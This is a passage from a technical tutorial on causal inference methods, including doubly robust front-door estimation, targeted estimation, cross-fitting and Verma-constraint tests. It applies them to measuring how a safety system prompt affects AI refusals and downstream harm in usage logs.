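| First reply, M₁ | R | 1{T = t} ÷ P(T) |
| User's next message, K | L | P(M₁ given t) ÷ P(M₁ given T) |
| Second reply, M₂ | R | 1{T = t} ÷ [ P(T) × P(K given T, M₁) ] |
| Harm, Y | L | P(M₁ given t) × P(M₂ given t, M₁, K) ÷ the same product with T |

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that the estimator is consistent and approximately normal in large samples if either all the models for L or all the models for R are right, even if the other set is wrong. The proof follows the telescoping shown in the table of estimates. If the models for L are right, the corrections for L variables average zero, and the corrections for R variables cancel against one another and the plug-in term, leaving only the primal-weighted mean, which is correct. If the models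 for R are right, the roles of L and R swap, and the dual-weighted mean remains.

In this application, the models for L describe people, including which operators choose the prompt, how users respond and who comes to harm, while the models for R describe software. A provider that has stored the model version and the complete inputs can estimate the probabilities in R by replaying each logged input many times under both settings. Its estimate of the mitigation's effect would then be consistent even if its models for L were wrong. Few other fields allow this kind of replay. Medical researchers, for instance, cannot rerun a patient's biology under the other treatment.

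The advantage comes with a drawback in long conversations, because dual weights multiply from turn to turn. In the earlier two-reply example, the prompt triples the refusal rate for both the first request and the rephrased one, so an account that was refused twice with the prompt off gets a weight of 3 × 3 = 9. Only 20 of the 10,000 accounts have this weight. After five refusals with the same ratio, the weight would be 243.

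When two consecutive variables belong to the same group and share the same earlier influences, their corrections merge, so the analyst can drop a variable and fit fewer models. The plain front-door version is therefore enough when a setting affects only one reply, even if the log also records the user's follow-up message.

### What simulations and one application show

Fulcher and colleagues tested the front-door estimator on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 records each. One variable influenced treatment and outcome but not the mediator. Leaving it out of every model, as if it were hidden, did not make the estimates worse, as expected under the front-door criterion.

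They then made some of the models wrong by omitting variables and interactions. With a wrong mediator model, the plug-in estimate was off by 88% of the true value, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 12% of datasets. With wrong outcome and treatment models, it was off by 31%, and its intervals contained the true value in 23% of datasets. The doubly robust estimate was off by less than 1% in both cases, and its intervals contained the true value in 95% and 94% of datasets.

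In their application, software sets the mediator. In a maternal health programme in Zanzibar, a mobile app put each pregnant woman in a risk category and then calculated how much she should save for the delivery. The researchers asked how much the higher recommendations for high-risk women changed what those women saved. Poverty and other unrecorded circumstances probably influenced both risk and savings, but the app's rule determined the recommendation.

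Among 4,102 women, the plug-in method attributed $0.22 of average savings to the recommendations, with an interval from $0.15 to $0.30. Weighting by the mediator model gave $0.02. The doubly robust estimate was $0.14, with an interval from −$0.03 to $0.32. Fulcher and colleagues conclude that the recommendations had an effect, because a test found no significant disagreement among the methods. But the doubly robust interval includes zero, so the evidence is weaker than the plug-in interval suggests. The tenfold gap between the plug-in and weighting estimates is also a reason to recheck the models, even if chance could explain it.

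Bhattacharya and colleagues simulated two more complicated graphs. One of them resembles the earlier example of users who rephrase refused requests, and the other has more missing arrows. The researchers generated data with hidden variables and fitted flexible regressions called generalised additive models. They made models wrong by dropping some of the inputs and interactions. Sample sizes ran from 200 to 15,000 in steps of 200, with 100 datasets at each size. The pattern of bias was the same in both graphs:

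| Wrong models | Plug-in | Primal weights | Dual weights | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| R only | Biased | Unbiased | Biased | Unbiased |
| L only | Biased | Biased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Both | Biased | Biased | Biased | Biased |

The doubly robust estimator gave the same result on a further 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes (5,000, 10,000 and 15,000). The true effects were 1.16 in one graph and −0.48 in the other. In the graph with more missing arrows, the researchers could also use the independences the graph implies to build a version of the estimator with lower variance. The reduction in variance was largest in small samples.

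These experiments confirm the algebra under favourable conditions, since the analyst always had the right graph. Some other simulation settings produced extreme weights, and the weighted estimates were then erratic even as the sample grew. Cutting off the largest weights smoothed the results but introduced a bias that more data did not remove.

Software exists for both methods. Fulcher and colleagues wrote the R package frontdoorpiie, and Bhattacharya and colleagues point to the Python package Ananke.

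### Effects identified without primal fixability

Some effects are identified even though T is not primal fixable, as in the earlier dashboard example. There, X is an account's record of violations, Z is the provider's recommendation, and X, T and Y are all in the same district.

Bhattacharya and colleagues give a nested weighting algorithm that covers every identified effect of one treatment on one outcome. It follows the decision procedure for identification until it has the districts that overlap T's district, and it stops if any of them is out of reach. Otherwise it keeps the records with T = t and divides by the ordinary probability of treatment. Then, for each of those districts, it multiplies by the kernel obtained through fixing and divides by the ordinary conditional probabilities of the same variables. In the dashboard example, the weight on Y is

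1{T = t} ÷ P(t | X, Z) × κ(Y | t, Z) ÷ P(Y | t, X, Z),

where κ is the kernel for harm obtained by fixing Z, X and T. Its mean is the formula given earlier for this example.

In the logs, harm depends statistically on the record of violations because the same users produce both. The ratio replaces the observed distribution of harm given that record with the distribution harm would have if we intervened to set all the other variables.

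Nested weighting is not doubly robust, because it needs a correct model for every variable in T's district. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran a simulation with a third graph, in which the outcome lay outside T's district. The estimator remained unbiased when they misspecified the outcome model but became biased when they misspecified the treatment model. In the dashboard example, the outcome lies inside the district, so the outcome model must be correct too.

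In some graphs, we can recover a little robustness. For a fuller version of the dashboard example, with background context and two variables in place of Z, Bhattacharya and colleagues construct an estimator that is consistent if the models for X and T are both correct and either the model for the Z variables or the outcome regression is correct. A provider that runs the dashboard could know how it makes recommendations. But the weights would still require accounts with the same record to receive different recommendations, so the estimator would lack the overlap it needs if the dashboard followed a fixed rule.

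*Estimating identifiable causal effects through double machine learning* (Jung, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) addresses the same gap. It extends double machine learning, which Gordon and colleagues used for back-door adjustment in the Facebook data, to effects that can be identified from a causal graph. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe the paper's objective as similar to their own.

### When every model is slightly wrong

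In practice, both sets of models are usually somewhat wrong. Kang and Schafer (2007) studied this case in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, and their results started a long debate.

They simulated estimating a population mean when half the outcomes are missing, which is equivalent to estimating E[Y(t)] for one arm under back-door adjustment. Four hidden variables determined both the outcome and whether it was observed. The analyst saw four transformed versions of these variables, which contained the same information, and naturally fitted a linear model for the outcome and a logistic model for the chance that the outcome was observed. Both models seemed to fit well. The outcome model explained 81% of the variance in one sample, and each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

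The true mean was 210, and the mean of the observed outcomes was 200. The table gives the results for 1,000 samples of 1,000 records, with both models wrong.

| Estimator | Average error | Root mean squared error | Median absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression alone | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting alone | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Augmented weighting | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

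On average, the augmented estimator was about twice as far from the truth as the unadjusted mean. A few samples with enormous weights caused most of this error, but even the median error was more than four times that of regression. The average error grew with more data, from only −5.12 at 200 records per sample. When either model was correct, the bias disappeared, as the theory predicts.

Kang and Schafer's *Rejoinder* (2007) answers replies that the journal published from several research teams. When James Robins and colleagues swapped the observed and missing groups, regression performed badly, and Kang and Schafer accept this result. In their original setup, the linear model predicted too high in some regions and too low in others, and the errors happened to cancel.

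Tan changed one of the transformed variables. Regression then fitted the observed outcomes almost perfectly but predicted the missing ones poorly, while Tan's doubly robust estimators did well. Ridgeway and McCaffrey added an interaction to the outcome and estimated the weights with a more flexible method, and doubly robust estimators clearly beat plain regression. Kang and Schafer reply that the fault in the outcome model was detectable from the data each time, and that after a simple repair, such as adding the missing interaction, regression performed as well as the best competitors.

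In *Comment*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) described two schools in the field, one "likelihood-oriented" and the other "weighting-based". They suggested a hybrid that uses weighting where the estimated probability is moderate and regression where it is small. Kang and Schafer liked the idea. By the end of the exchange, they were not recommending regression for routine use, and they agreed that doubly robust methods often work well. Their remaining criticism was a warning about small probabilities, where a small absolute error causes a large error in the weight.

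This can happen in two places in the front-door estimator, which divides by the probability of the prompt and by the probability of the reply. Suppose the model refused only 2% of requests with the prompt off, instead of 20%. Refused accounts with the prompt off would then have a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = 30, and a mediator model that estimated the refusal rate at 1% would double that weight to 60. Using the full text of the reply as the mediator would produce far larger weights.

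An analyst should inspect the largest weights and compare the plug-in, primal, dual and doubly robust estimates. If the estimates differ by more than sampling noise can explain, at least one model is wrong. Replay helps with the weights by replacing a fitted refusal rate with a measured one, but rare replies still get large weights. Sequential regression and targeted estimation, described in the next section, avoid some of the probability models.

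### A wrong graph stays wrong

Double robustness does not correct for a wrong causal graph. In the earlier example where refusal rates depend on the hidden type of account, a doubly robust estimator converges to the front-door formula's −3.6 points instead of the true −5.75, even with perfect models. Fulcher and colleagues say that their estimator does not remove concerns about hidden confounding of the mediator, and they recommend a sensitivity analysis where such confounding is plausible.

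Comparing the estimates cannot reveal this kind of error either. In the front-door graph, the plug-in, primal and dual calculations are three ways of writing one formula, so they agree for any distribution of T, M and Y, including distributions produced by a different graph. If all three give −3.6, the analyst learns that the models fit the log, but not whether an unlogged factor influences both refusal and harm.

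## Fitting the models: text, machine learning and repeated users

The front-door estimator in the previous section uses the probability of each reply under each setting. If replies are only "refused" or "complied", this means estimating one refusal rate per context. A richer description of the reply, with its length, a hedging score and some numbers summarising its meaning, would require estimating the joint distribution of all these features and summing over every combination of their values. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. Guo and Nabi rewrite the estimator so that it needs only regressions and yes-or-no classifiers, which standard machine learning handles well.

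### Regressions in place of reply probabilities

Accounts that had setting t already show Y(t) in the log. Only the accounts with the other setting, here called s, need a prediction. Guo and Nabi split the formula along this line. For the front-door graph,

E[Y(t)] = E[1{T = t} Y] + E[π(s | X) B(X)],

where π(s | X) is the probability of setting s in context X. B(X) is the harm to expect among accounts with setting s if they received the replies that setting t produces. The analyst gets B from two regressions:

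1. Among accounts with setting s, regress harm on the reply and the context. This gives the outcome model μ(s, M, X).
2. Apply that model to the accounts with setting t, using the replies they actually received, and regress the predictions on X.

The second regression averages over replies without a model of their probabilities, because the accounts with setting t supply a sample of them.

In the invented population, harmful accounts with the prompt on made up 0.119 of all accounts. With the prompt off, harm followed 8% of refusals and 16% of compliant replies. With the prompt on, the model refused 60% of requests, so applying the prompt-off harm rates to those accounts gives B = 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.112. Half the accounts had the prompt off, so E[Y(1)] = 0.119 + 0.5 × 0.112 = 0.175, which is the correct value.

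For the conversation with two replies, the analyst works backwards from the outcome, first regressing harm on the whole conversation among accounts with setting s. Further regressions average over the second reply using accounts with setting t, then over the user's message using accounts with s, and finally over the first reply using accounts with t.

### Density ratios from classifiers

For accounts with setting s, the dual weight from the previous section is a ratio of two reply probabilities, known as a density ratio. Bayes' rule turns this ratio into

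[ P(t | M, X) ÷ P(s | M, X) ] × [ π(s | X) ÷ π(t | X) ].

Both factors come from classifiers that predict the setting. One uses the reply and the context, and the other uses only the context. In the invented population, 75% of refused requests came from accounts with the prompt on, so the odds are 3 to 1. Half of all accounts had the prompt on, so the second factor is 1. The ratio is therefore 3, which equals 0.6 ÷ 0.2.

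Fitting with classifiers is also fast. In Guo and Nabi's simulations with 250 to 8,000 records, it took 0.1 to 0.7 seconds, compared with 5.5 to 365 seconds for a kernel method that estimates the ratio directly.

The method does give up some robustness. In the previous section, a correct mediator model was enough by itself. Now the ratio contains the treatment model π, so an error in π spoils the ratio too. For the front-door graph, Guo and Nabi show that any one of these combinations is enough for consistency:

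- both regressions, μ and B
- the outcome regression μ and the treatment model π
- both classifiers

The requirement on B is weaker than it looks. B has to average the fitted μ correctly, even if μ itself is wrong.

### One-step and targeted estimation

The one-step estimator adds the average of the estimated influence function to the regression estimate. For the front-door graph it is the average over all records of four terms:

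- 1{T = t} × Y
- 1{T = s} × B(X)
- 1{T = s} × density ratio × { Y − μ(s, M, X) }
- 1{T = t} × π(s | X) ÷ π(t | X) × { μ(s, M, X) − B(X) }

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a harm rate of 0.2 for every account with the prompt off. The first two terms then give 0.219. The prediction errors average −0.12 after refusals (weight 3) and −0.04 after compliant replies (weight 0.5). The third term is −0.044, which restores the estimate to 0.175.

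Adding a correction can push an estimate outside the possible range, for instance to a negative harm rate. Targeted minimum loss-based estimation (TMLE) adjusts the fitted models instead:

1. Refit the treatment model by logistic regression, starting from its old predictions and adding B as the only input.
2. Shift the outcome model by a constant, chosen so that its weighted prediction errors average zero. For a yes-or-no outcome, make the shift on the log-odds scale.
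3. Recompute B from the shifted outcome model and shift it in the same way.

The analyst repeats these steps until the average influence function is negligible, then puts the adjusted models into the original formula. In the example, the weighted harm rate among accounts with the prompt off is 0.112, so step 2 lowers the prediction from 0.2 to 0.112. The formula then gives 0.175, and no further correction is needed. Since the estimate is an average of logged outcomes and predicted probabilities, it must lie between 0 and 1.

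Guo and Nabi tested this with a yes-or-no outcome and 250 records per dataset. When overlap was good, the one-step and targeted estimates all stayed between 0 and 1. In the most extreme of four scenarios, where the true mean was 0.926, 15.9% of one-step estimates fell outside that range, while no targeted estimates did.

Targeting also reduces noise when overlap is weak. In another simulation, treatment probabilities ranged from 0.001 to 0.999. With 500 records and classifier ratios, the one-step estimate had a standard deviation of 4.44 and the targeted estimate had one of 1.12. With 2,000 records, the standard deviations were 1.46 and 0.73. Both estimates had little bias, so the targeted version is the better default for safety outcomes, which are often rare and close to zero.

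### How accurate the models must be

Each correction multiplies the error of a regression by the error of a ratio. The standard errors are valid if every such product shrinks faster than sampling noise, which falls like n^(−1/2). If the regression's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/b) and the ratio's faster than n^(−1/r), this requires

1/b + 1/r ≥ 1/2.

One model's error can therefore shrink slowly if the error of the model paired with it shrinks quickly, and not every model's error has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With a million records, a regression error of n^(−2/5) is about 0.004 and a ratio error of n^(−1/5) is about 0.06. Their product is about 0.00025, a quarter of the noise level of 0.001.

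Guo and Nabi checked the condition by adding artificial errors that shrank at chosen rates. As the sample grew, the bias became negligible relative to the noise at the rates just given and when n^(−1/3) was paired with n^(−1/6), but not in three slower pairings.

Jung, Tian and Bareinboim (2024), in *Unified Covariate Adjustment for Causal Inference*, derive a similar estimator in a different way. In the front-door formula the treatment appears twice, once fixed at t and once averaged over. They copy the treatment column and shuffle the copy, so that each record has its real setting and an unrelated one. The regressions use one column for each purpose. They also use classifiers to estimate the ratios, and the error is again a sum of products.

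Their timing experiment shows why this matters for text. Fulcher and colleagues' front-door estimator sums over mediator values, so its running time rose steeply towards a 300-second limit as the number of mediators increased from 2 to 100. The new estimator scaled well. At sample sizes from 2,500 to 20,000, it also had smaller errors when the researchers added noise of size n^(−1/4) to the fitted models.

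Jung and colleagues' method covers some questions that Guo and Nabi's does not, including ones that combine data from several populations. Guo and Nabi's method adds targeting and does not use the shuffled copy. Neither method covers the earlier dashboard example, whose formula is a quotient of sums.

### Flexible models and what they cost

Simple models can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Guo and Nabi simulated a population with interactions between variables and fitted linear models that omitted the interactions. With classifier ratios and targeting, the bias stayed near 0.59 as the sample grew from 500 to 2,000, but the intervals narrowed, so the share of 95% intervals containing the true value fell from 88% to 76%. Super Learner, which combines the predictions of several kinds of model, cut the bias to 0.18 at 2,000 records, and its intervals contained the true value 88%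 of the time, still below the intended 95%.

The application estimates how parents' socioeconomic status affected their children's annual income as adults, using data on 634 children born in Jyväskylä, Finland, between 1964 and 1968. It assumes that socioeconomic status has no direct effect on education or income, so the whole effect runs through other recorded variables such as school grades.

| Comparison | Linear regressions, euros (95% interval) | One-step with Super Learner, euros (95% interval) |
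| --- | --- | --- |
| High versus middle status | 900 (186 to 1,613) | 674 (−1,846 to 3,193) |
| Middle versus low status | 199 (−93 to 491) | 100 (−1,617 to 1,817) |

The targeted estimates were within a euro of the one-step estimates. An analyst who used only linear regressions would have reported a clear effect of high status, but the interval from the flexible analysis included negative effects. The true effect is unknown, so the wider interval doesn't prove that the flexible estimate is better, but the narrow interval depends on the linear models being correct.

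Missing arrows in the graph can help recover some precision. When Guo and Nabi removed one arrow from a simulated graph and used the independence this implied, the variance fell to less than a third of its previous value.

Converting text into the numbers a regression needs loses information, which is a source of error. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study this loss when researchers predict how a language model will perform on new kinds of text. Any information the numerical summary omits is missing from both the density ratio and the outcome model, so double robustness does not protect against the loss. In deployment logs, a summary that omits how blunt a request was would leave part of the confounding between refusal and harm in place, even though the log holds the full text.

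### Cross-fitting, with folds split by account

Flexible models can memorise their training data. An outcome model that has memorised the log makes almost no prediction errors on it, so the correction built from those errors is close to zero. Cross-fitting avoids this. The analyst divides the data into, say, five folds, fits the models on four, predicts in the fifth, and repeats this until every record has a prediction from models that were not fitted to it.

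Random forests, which average many decision trees, easily overfit their training data. In one of Guo and Nabi's simulations with 2,000 records, targeted estimates from random forests had a bias of 0.19, and 83% of their intervals contained the true value. With five-fold cross-fitting, the bias fell to 0.07 and coverage rose to 96%. Cross-fitting does not always help, though. It reduced the coverage of the one-step estimator with kernel ratios from 52% to 47%.

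Because one account sends many messages, the standard procedure needs to change for usage logs so that all messages from an account are in the same fold. If the analyst instead assigns messages to five folds at random, a message from an account with 50 messages has on average 39 others from that account in its training data. A flexible model can then identify the account from its topics and phrasing and use its known outcome to predict harm, so the prediction is not really out of sample.

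If operators choose the mitigation, each operator's data should stay together when the data are split. Otherwise the treatment classifier can learn which features identify an operator's product and use them to predict that operator's setting, which pushes the estimated probabilities towards 0 and 1.

### How many independent records the log contains

Repeated users also affect standard errors. If each account contributes m messages and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of an average is larger than for independent messages by a factor of

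1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 50 messages per account and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. A million messages then carry about as much information as 170,000 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.4 times the naive one. More messages from the same 20,000 accounts would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent messages can't exceed 200,000.

Weak correlation within large groups can increase the variance even more. If the same million messages come from 200 operators with 5,000 each, a correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the variance by 51, leaving the equivalent of about 20,000 independent messages.

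The relevant correlation is between the records' influence-function values, not their raw outcomes. The analyst can avoid estimating it by summing these values within each account or operator and computing the standard error from the totals. In the invented population, the front-door estimate had a standard error of 0.35 percentage points when all 10,000 accounts were independent. If 200 operators had 50 accounts each, with a correlation of 0.1 between accounts of the same operator, the standard error would be 0.85 points, and the 95% interval would run from −6.7 to −3.3 instead of −5.7 to −4.3. Guo and Nabi's theory assumes independent records, so the analyst has to add the summing step.

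### When the reply probabilities are known

A provider that stores its model need not estimate the mediator's probabilities from the log.

Models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and many systems can return the probability of each token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply under the prompt that was used. Running the same reply through the model under the other prompt gives a second probability, and the ratio of the two is the exact density ratio. The calculation has to use the original sampling settings because they change the probabilities and can make some tokens impossible.

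For a coarser mediator such as refusal, the provider can replay requests with the prompt on and off. Counting refusals works if the model refuses reasonably often, but if it refuses none of 20 replays with the prompt off, the estimated ratio is infinite. A classifier trained on replies pooled from many requests gives a more stable estimate. Because the provider replays each request equally often with the prompt on and off, the second factor in Bayes' rule is 1, and the ratio no longer depends on how operators chose their settings.

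The analyst can also use replay to compute B, by generating fresh replies to each logged request under setting t and averaging the outcome model's predictions over them. When B and the density ratio are both known, the products of errors in the one-step estimator are zero, so the models of harm and of the operators' choices need not meet any rate condition, and improving them only reduces the noise.

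Exact probabilities also make it safe to summarise the request in numbers, because the stored model takes the full text as input. None of this helps if the graph is wrong, for example because the replay lacks a memory note that the original call included.

### The cost of long replies

Exact weights can still be useless. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

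(Σ w)² ÷ Σ w².

In the invented population, each of the 5,000 accounts with the prompt off has a weight of 3 or 0.5 when the target is the mean with the prompt on. The weighting reduces their effective number to 2,500, which is a tolerable loss.

With the full text of the reply as the mediator, each token multiplies the weight by a further ratio. Suppose the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal and each token adds 0.02 to its variance, which means that a token's probability typically differs by about 14% between the prompts. If the total variance is v, the effective sample is n ÷ e^v. For a million records:

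| Tokens in the reply | Variance of the log weight | Effective sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 368,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 135,000 |
| 200 | 4 | 18,000 |
| 300 | 6 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 10 | 45 |

To get an effective sample of 10,000 from replies of 500 tokens, the provider would need 220 million records.

Computing the effective sample from the logged weights might not reveal how severe the problem is. In the last row, the result would usually be in the hundreds, because the enormous weights that dominate the theoretical average are too rare to appear among a million records. A moderate figure may therefore not rule out a problem, although a low one reliably indicates one.

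Poor overlap also magnifies other errors. Lin and colleagues measure overlap by the mean squared density ratio, which equals the sample size n divided by the effective sample size when the weights average 1. Their bound on the error from lost information grows with the square root of this measure. For replies of 500 tokens, that makes the bound about 150 times as wide as it would be with equal weights, if all else is the same. Grouping replies into a few kinds, as discussed earlier, avoids most of this increase.

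### Rare harms and extreme weights

Serious harms are rare, so precision depends more on the number of harmful cases than on the number of records. Even in a randomised comparison with equal arms, an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction requires about 350 harmful cases in the arm without the mitigation and 280 in the arm with it. If harm follows one record in 10,000 without the mitigation, each arm needs about 3.5 million records, and more if weighting or repeated users reduce precision.

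When harmful cases are rare, each fold should contain some, because a model trained on none will predict zero everywhere. To save computing time, the analyst can keep every harmful record and 1% of the others, as long as each harmless record kept is counted 100 times. Large weights are especially dangerous when there are so few harmful cases. In a log with 100 harmful cases, one with a weight of 60 can affect the estimate more than half of the other 99 do combined.

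One response is to cap the weights, which keeps the population the same but introduces bias. In the invented population, capping the dual weights at 2 reduces the weight on refused accounts with the prompt off from 3 to 2. The weighted harm rate with the prompt on drops from 17.5% to 16.7%, so the estimated reduction is 5.8 points instead of 5. The cap causes less bias in a doubly robust estimator, because the weights multiply prediction errors, which average zero if the outcome model is right.

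The other response is to drop accounts whose probability of treatment is close to 0 or 1, but this changes which accounts the estimate describes. Suppose 10% of accounts are so risky that 99% of them have the prompt on, and the prompt cuts the harm rate by 20 points among these accounts and by 3 points among the rest. The average reduction is 4.7 points, but after trimming the analyst estimates 3. That estimate is correct for accounts whose operators might have chosen either way, but it leaves out the accounts a safety team probably cares about most.

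Dropping records because their *reply* has an extreme weight is worse. The prompt influences the reply, so this leaves different kinds of request in the two arms, and the estimate no longer describes the effect for any fixed group of accounts. Using coarser reply categories is a better remedy.

### Software

Guo and Nabi's R package *flexCausal* (2026) implements their estimators. The analyst passes a dataset and a list of one-headed and two-headed arrows to the main function, *estADMG*. The function checks whether the treatment is fixable or primal fixable and picks the matching estimator. If the treatment is neither, the function stops with an error, even though the effect may still be identified. In the earlier example with a satisfaction rating, the analyst would have to remove the rating from the graph first.

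Several of the function's defaults are unsuitable for usage logs. Machine learning, cross-fitting and clipping of extreme probabilities are all off. Targeting stops once the average influence function is below 0.01, but an error of that size would be ten times a harm rate of 0.1%. The function also has no option for assigning folds by account or supplying known reply probabilities, so a provider that wants either has to write its own code using the formulas above.

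*Ananke* (Lee, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) describes a Python package that represents several kinds of causal graph, including ADMGs. The package's *Python Module Index* lists modules for identification and for estimating the mean outcome under an intervention, and one of its tutorials covers semiparametric estimation. The package is convenient for checking a graph before fitting anything.

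### Diagnostics to report

A reader can judge an estimate from usage logs much better if the analyst publishes the following with it:

- the number of messages, accounts, operators and harmful cases under each setting
- the unit used to split the folds, and how much the estimate changes when the random split changes
- the accuracy of each model's predicted probabilities on held-out accounts, checked separately for records with large weights
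- the range of treatment probabilities, the largest weights and the effective sample size for each correction
- the average density ratio among accounts with setting s, which should be close to 1
- the regression, one-step and targeted estimates side by side
- standard errors that treat accounts as independent, and others that treat only operators as independent
- estimates at several trimming thresholds chosen in advance, with the number and kind of accounts dropped at each
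- if replay supplied the probabilities, the refusal rate in replays under the original setting compared with the rate in the log

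## Testing the graph against the data

The diagnostics in the last list show whether the fitted models describe the log, but not whether the graph is right. Some missing arrows imply that two quantities in the logged distribution are equal, so the graph is wrong if those quantities clearly differ.

The simplest implication to test is a conditional independence. If T → M → Y is the whole graph, with no hidden confounding, then harm should be equally common among refused requests with the prompt on and off. In the invented population the rates are 0.17 and 0.08, a gap far too large to be chance in a log of 10,000 accounts, so the data rule out this graph. Adding T ↔ Y gives the front-door graph, which explains the gap but no longer implies equal rates, so this test cannot check it.

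### Saturated graphs

A graph is saturated if it implies no such equality. Bhattacharya and colleagues give an algorithm that detects saturation by examining every pair of logged variables, where V is the earlier variable and W is the later one.

1. Fix as many variables as possible other than W, and note which variables remain in W's district.
2. Check whether V has an arrow into any member of that district in the original graph. If it does, this pair forces no equality.
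3. Otherwise, go back to the original graph and fix as many variables as possible other than V and W. If more than one district remains, the pair forces an equality.

The graph is saturated if no pair of variables imposes an equality constraint on the observed data. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that their algorithm for checking this always gives the right answer, and it runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

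In the front-door graph, T has an arrow into M and M has one into Y, so only the pair T and Y needs checking. Fixing M and then T leaves Y alone in its district, and T has no arrow into Y. But if the analyst fixes only M, T ↔ Y keeps T and Y in the same district, so the graph is saturated.

No amount of data on T, M and Y alone can refute the front-door graph. For any log of these variables, we can construct an example in which the model refuses at the logged rate for each setting, and a hidden factor U determines both who gets the prompt and how likely harm is after each reply, with probabilities copied from the log. This example satisfies the graph and reproduces the log exactly. The same holds if we add a logged context X that influences all three variables, and for the earlier graph of a conversation with two replies.

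### Verma constraints

Other equalities appear only after fixing a variable. They are called Verma constraints, after 1990 work by Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl. Bhattacharya and colleagues illustrate them with a four-variable graph. In the notation used here, it is the front-door graph plus an earlier variable Z, with arrows Z → T and Z → M.

Z and Y have no edge between them, yet no ordinary adjustment makes them independent. They are associated through M, and adjusting for M opens the path Z → T ↔ Y, because M is an effect of the collider T. Fixing M removes the association. The graph therefore requires that

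Σₜ P(T = t | Z) E[Y | T = t, M = m, Z]

be the same for every value of Z. This sum is the harm rate that would follow if someone set the reply to m.

For example, suppose the sign-up page preselected the strict prompt for a random half of the operators in the invented population. With preselection, 90% of risky accounts and 30% of others have the prompt on; without it, 70% and 10% do. The overall shares are still 80% and 20%. After a compliant answer, the harm rates are:

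| Sign-up page | Share with prompt on | Harm, prompt on | Harm, prompt off | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preselected | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.1375 | 0.25 |
| Not preselected | 0.4 | 0.3625 | 0.175 | 0.25 |

The harm rates differ between the rows, but the averages agree, as the graph requires. If a hidden factor also influenced both refusal and harm, the analyst could no longer fix M, and the graph would be saturated again.

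In the earlier dashboard example, which uses the napkin graph, the formula had to give the same answer with or without the provider's recommendation. *Causal Inference with the Napkin Graph* (2025) traces this equality to a Verma constraint.

### Testing the front-door graph with an auxiliary variable

Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, turn the four-variable constraint into a test. They call Z an anchor and require three things:

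- M lies on a causal path from T to Y.
- T does not affect Z. Z is associated with T, and also with Y among records that have the same T and M.
- Equalities in the data come from missing arrows, not from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption is a version of faithfulness.

They prove that if the constraint holds under these conditions, T is primal fixable, and the front-door formula with Z included in the context gives T's effect. An analyst can check the associations in the second condition from the log. These associations matter because an irrelevant anchor, such as a random account number, would satisfy the equality under any graph.

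To run the test, the analyst weights each record with the primal or dual weights used earlier for estimation and fits two regressions of harm, one on the reply alone and one on the reply and the anchor. If adding the anchor improves the fit by more than chance would, the analyst rejects the graph. Otherwise, the analyst can reuse the fitted weights to estimate the effect.

Bhattacharya and Nabi ran 200 trials at each of several sample sizes from 200 to 20,000, with data from two graphs that met the front-door conditions and two that did not. As the samples grew, the tests soon accepted correct graphs about 95% of the time, and they accepted wrong ones less often. At 5,000 records, effect estimates had an average bias of 0.04 when the tests correctly accepted a graph and 0.28 when they wrongly accepted one.

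They also applied the test to the Framingham Heart Study, asking how smoking affects heart disease, with hypertension as the mediator and past hypertension as the anchor. The front-door graph passed with a p-value of 0.5, and the estimated increase in risk was 1.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.1). However, the test probably missed a real direct effect, because smoking also damages the heart in ways that don't involve blood pressure, such as by promoting clots.

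The test also depends on its regression models. Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, simulated what happens when some of them are wrong. The dual test rejected one correct graph in 76% of datasets with 500 records and in all of those with 10,000. A new doubly robust test rejected correct graphs in only 2% to 7% of datasets. It detected a direct effect in 52.5% of datasets with 500 records and in all of those with 4,000. It detected hidden confounding of the mediator less often, in 9% of datasets with 500 records and 80.5% of those with 10,000. The new test works only when the anchor and mediator are discrete, which suits a label such as "refused".

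When the constraint holds, it can also make the effect estimate more precise. In one simulation, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the variance by a factor of about 1.7. *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (Nabi, Guo and Liu, 2026) extends this approach to other graphs with a single Verma constraint, but the full theory for several constraints at once is still open.

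A preselected default is a promising anchor for usage logs because it influences the operator's choice and users probably never see it. The provider has to check that no other settings changed at the same time. Guo and colleagues suggest using an earlier version of the mediator, which here would be an operator's refusal rate before it chose a prompt. But risky users may have raised that rate, and they also cause harm later. This would link Z and Y through a hidden cause, and the test could then reject the graph even though the effect is identifiable.

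### Replaying logged requests

Jin and Syrgkanis rerun language models on stored contexts to help estimate how well each model performs. A provider can also rerun models this way to test part of the graph. This test is a new derivation and has not been published as a method.

If the front-door graph is right and X holds the model's whole input apart from T, the reply depends only on T, X and chance. The refusal rate in the log should then match the rate when the provider sets T = t and reruns the same calls. Suppose instead that the original calls also contained an unlogged input V, such as a memory note about the user. The refusal rate in the log is then

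P(M = 1 | T = t, X = x) = Σᵥ P(V = v | T = t, X = x) × r(t, x, v),

where r is the model's refusal rate given its full input. The replayed rate is r(t, x, no note), which will usually be different if the notes matter. The provider can run the comparison as follows:

1. Sample logged calls made under each setting.
2. Rerun each call, say 20 times, under the setting it originally had.
3. Record the logged reply as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and subtract the share of reruns that ended in refusal.
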